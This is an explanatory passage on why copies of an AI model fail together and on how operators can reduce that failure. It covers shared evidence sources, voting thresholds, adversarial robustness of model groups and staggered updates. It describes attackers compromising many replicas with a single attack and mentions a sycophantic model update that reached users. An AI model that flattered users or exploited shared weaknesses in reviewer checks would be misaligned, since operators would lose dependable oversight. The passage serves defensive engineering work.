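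Suppose five reviewers vote, three approvals are enough to pass, and at least three of the reviewers share one data feed. A single fault in that feed could then cause a wrong approval, so the minimum number of faults needed is 1. He and Yu prove that adding more reviewers never raises this minimum if the required number of approvals stays at three. To raise it, the company has to separate the sources or require more approvals.

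He and Yu also simulated groups of three reviewers in which two approvals were enough to allow an action. The table shows how often a group approved an unsafe action when one source of evidence was faulty.

| | Same evidence | Separate evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97.3% | 6.7% |
| Different models | 96.8% | 6.7% |

These figures come from a simulation with no language model, in which preset probabilities determined whether each reviewer made a mistake. Reviewers who saw the faulty evidence were assumed to usually approve, so the result follows largely from that assumption.

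He and Yu prepared 120 tasks for tests with real models but left the tests to later work. Of these tasks, 80 contain an unsafe proposal and 40 a safe one. In one task, the proposal is to delete a database copy that is still answering three queries. One monitoring system wrongly reports no queries, while two other sources show them. Each source contains enough information for a correct decision, so an experimenter can give all reviewers the faulty report or give each a different source.

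*Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of changing the model and changing the data source, using small real models of about 4 billion parameters. Two checks had to approve each action. The second check used either the same model as the first or a different one, and either the same upstream data or an independent copy. Using an independent copy of the data reduced the approval of unsafe actions by 40.9 percentage points, and using a different model reduced it by 11.3.

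The result supports He and Yu's argument, but the size of the effect depends on how often the shared source is wrong, and Zheng and colleagues deliberately made it wrong in many of their scenarios. They did not find the same benefit on questions about financial documents. One of the models also wrongly rejected more good actions when it checked the independent source (26.5%) than when it checked the shared one (12.1%).

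Separate sources can still share a fault, and their agreement may then be misleading. *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) studied agents that use several tools to identify cyberattacks. A standard statistical method estimated each tool's reliability from the agreement among the tools' answers. When two tools had the same persistent fault, the method rated the faulty tools as almost certainly reliable. A company with three exchange-rate feeds should therefore find out whether two of them get their rates from the same supplier.

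### Inputs chosen by an attacker

An attacker may look for the input that makes the most copies fail. ρ is a poor measure of this risk because it averages over ordinary cases, which may never include the attacker's input.

*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different attacks are needed to compromise a chosen share of a group of models. The group's systemic adversarial robustness is this number divided by the size of the group. For example, if an attacker wants to compromise 17 of 20 models, the robustness is 1/20, or 0.05, when one attack works on all 17, and 17/20, or 0.85, when each needs its own attack.

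Replicas with the same context and no sampling noise have the lowest robustness possible for a group that can be attacked at all. An attack that works on one works on all, so a thousand replicas would have a robustness of 0.001. Sampling noise may make some replicas resist a particular attempt, but an attacker who can try again will often overcome that resistance.

In tests on models that recognise handwritten digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that it took more separate attacks to compromise groups with more varied architectures and training. They then trained 20 varied models further on labels from a single teacher model. After this, far fewer attacks were enough to compromise 85% of the group. Each model on its own was about as easy to attack as before, so testing the models one at a time would have missed the change.

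They found a similar pattern in language models. Groups trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1 or Claude Opus had lower estimated robustness than the models they were built from. These estimates depend on the attacks the researchers could find, so robustness might be even lower against a more capable attacker.

Using different models and separate inputs both help against an attacker, who may need a different attack for each model and may have to break into several sources to tamper with all the inputs. An attacker who can write to a document that every copy reads doesn't need to break into several sources.

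### Private noise

Using a higher temperature or giving each copy a different instruction is much cheaper than adding a second model. Both changes lowered ρ in experiments by Begin and colleagues, but an operator should also check how often copies fail together, because ρ can fall even when joint failures don't fall much.

Private noise helps most on tasks where a copy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. If a model gets an invoice wrong on 99% of attempts, fresh random draws will rarely produce a correct answer. This fits the tiny benefit Li and Hai found from voting among samples of one model.

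Some differences in instructions help more than others. Begin and colleagues found that separate roles worked fairly well, but Nogueira and colleagues found that different styles of prompt barely improved voting. A role can change what an agent looks for, whereas asking a model to think step by step or be creative may leave it with the same misunderstanding of the problem.

### How many votes to require

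Any correlation that remains limits what voting can achieve. Li and Hai show this by splitting each agent's hidden score into a shared part and a private part:

score = √r × W + √(1 − r) × ε.

All agents share the same W, but each has its own ε. Both variables follow a standard normal distribution. The correlation between two agents' scores is r, which is not the correlation between their failures. An agent makes a mistake when its score exceeds a limit, which is 0.84 if each agent is right 80% of the time.

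In a very large committee, the private parts cancel out. The majority is then wrong whenever the shared part, √r × W, exceeds the limit by itself. If a is the accuracy of one agent and Φ is the cumulative distribution of the bell curve, the majority's error approaches

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(a)/√r).

If each copy is right 80% of the time and r is 0.84, the average Li and Hai measured for copies of one model, an infinite committee would still be wrong about 18% of the time, compared with 20% for one copy. If r is 0.59, the average for open-weight models from different families, the committee would be wrong about 14% of the time. More votes cannot reduce these error rates further, so the operator has to lower r or improve the agents.

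The operator can also change how many approvals an action needs. Requiring more approvals blocks more bad actions but also more good ones, so it makes sense when a wrong approval does more harm than a wrong rejection. But correlation weakens the protection. Suppose five agents each approve 25% of bad invoices. All five would approve about 0.1% of bad invoices if their errors were independent, but about 3.8% with an r of 0.5.

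The best threshold also depends on whether errors correlate on good cases or bad ones. Suppose three copies vote on invoices, and each approves 80% of good invoices and 10% of bad ones.

- If the copies vote independently on good invoices but always agree on bad ones, a majority accepts 90% of good invoices and a unanimous vote only 51%. Both rules accept 10% of bad invoices, so unanimity has a cost and no benefit. A vote of two to one is even better evidence of a good invoice than a unanimous one, because the copies never disagree about a bad invoice.
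- If the copies always agree on good invoices but vote independently on bad ones, both rules accept 80% of good invoices. Unanimity reduces the share of bad invoices accepted from 2.8% to 0.1%, so the stricter rule is clearly better.

An operator therefore needs to measure approval rates and correlations separately for good and bad cases, then calculate the expected loss for each threshold. Li and Hai did this with half of their test items and checked the chosen thresholds on the other half. Weighting the two kinds of mistake by severity reduced the loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Accounting for correlation as well raised the reduction to 16%. So most of the benefit came from the weighting, which an operator can do without measuring any correlation.

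### Staggered updates

A company can limit the harm from a faulty update by installing updates in stages. Suppose it updates half of its copies and waits a week before updating the rest. If it always finds and withdraws bad updates within that week, the second half never runs them. The second half's failure rate then stays constant, so updates no longer cause correlation between failures in the two halves.

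The delay helps only if it is longer than the time needed to notice a fault. OpenAI's sycophantic update reached all users within about a day, and the company did not decide until two days later that the behaviour was unacceptable. The first group must also be large and varied enough to reveal the problem, since OpenAI's small user trial had looked good.

Delaying an update is harmful when it corrects a known fault. If Waymo had withheld its software update for closed freeway lanes from half of its cars, those cars would have kept the old weakness for longer. A company may therefore want to stagger ordinary updates but release urgent fixes to all copies at once, accepting the risk that a fix is faulty.

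### Fewer channels between replicas

Closing a channel prevents one copy's failure from causing another's, but it doesn't change the effects of shared weights and shared input. It also blocks useful information, such as a warning that a supplier's bank details are false. If timing is the only problem, a random delay like the one in the routers can help without closing the channel.

Agents can pass on mistakes through channels that are easy to overlook. If one agent writes a program and another writes its tests, the second may read the first one's code or notes and pick up the same misunderstanding of the task. The tests then confirm the mistake. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) therefore argues that a separate tester helps only if it does not adopt the first agent's interpretation of the task. Even then, two agents that use the same model may make some of the same mistakes because they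 learned from the same data.

Replicas that write to the same records inevitably affect one another. If two of them check an unpaid invoice at the same moment, both may find it due and pay it. Zheng and colleagues tested this kind of problem by changing a record between the last check and the action. Even a correct check by an independent source did not help, because the record had changed since the check.

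Zheng and colleagues recorded no unsafe actions in 216 trials when the database repeated the whole check in the same indivisible step as the change. Repeating only some of the conditions prevented only the failures those conditions covered. The researchers also gave each request its own identifier, so that an agent that lost the reply and retried could not carry out the same action twice.
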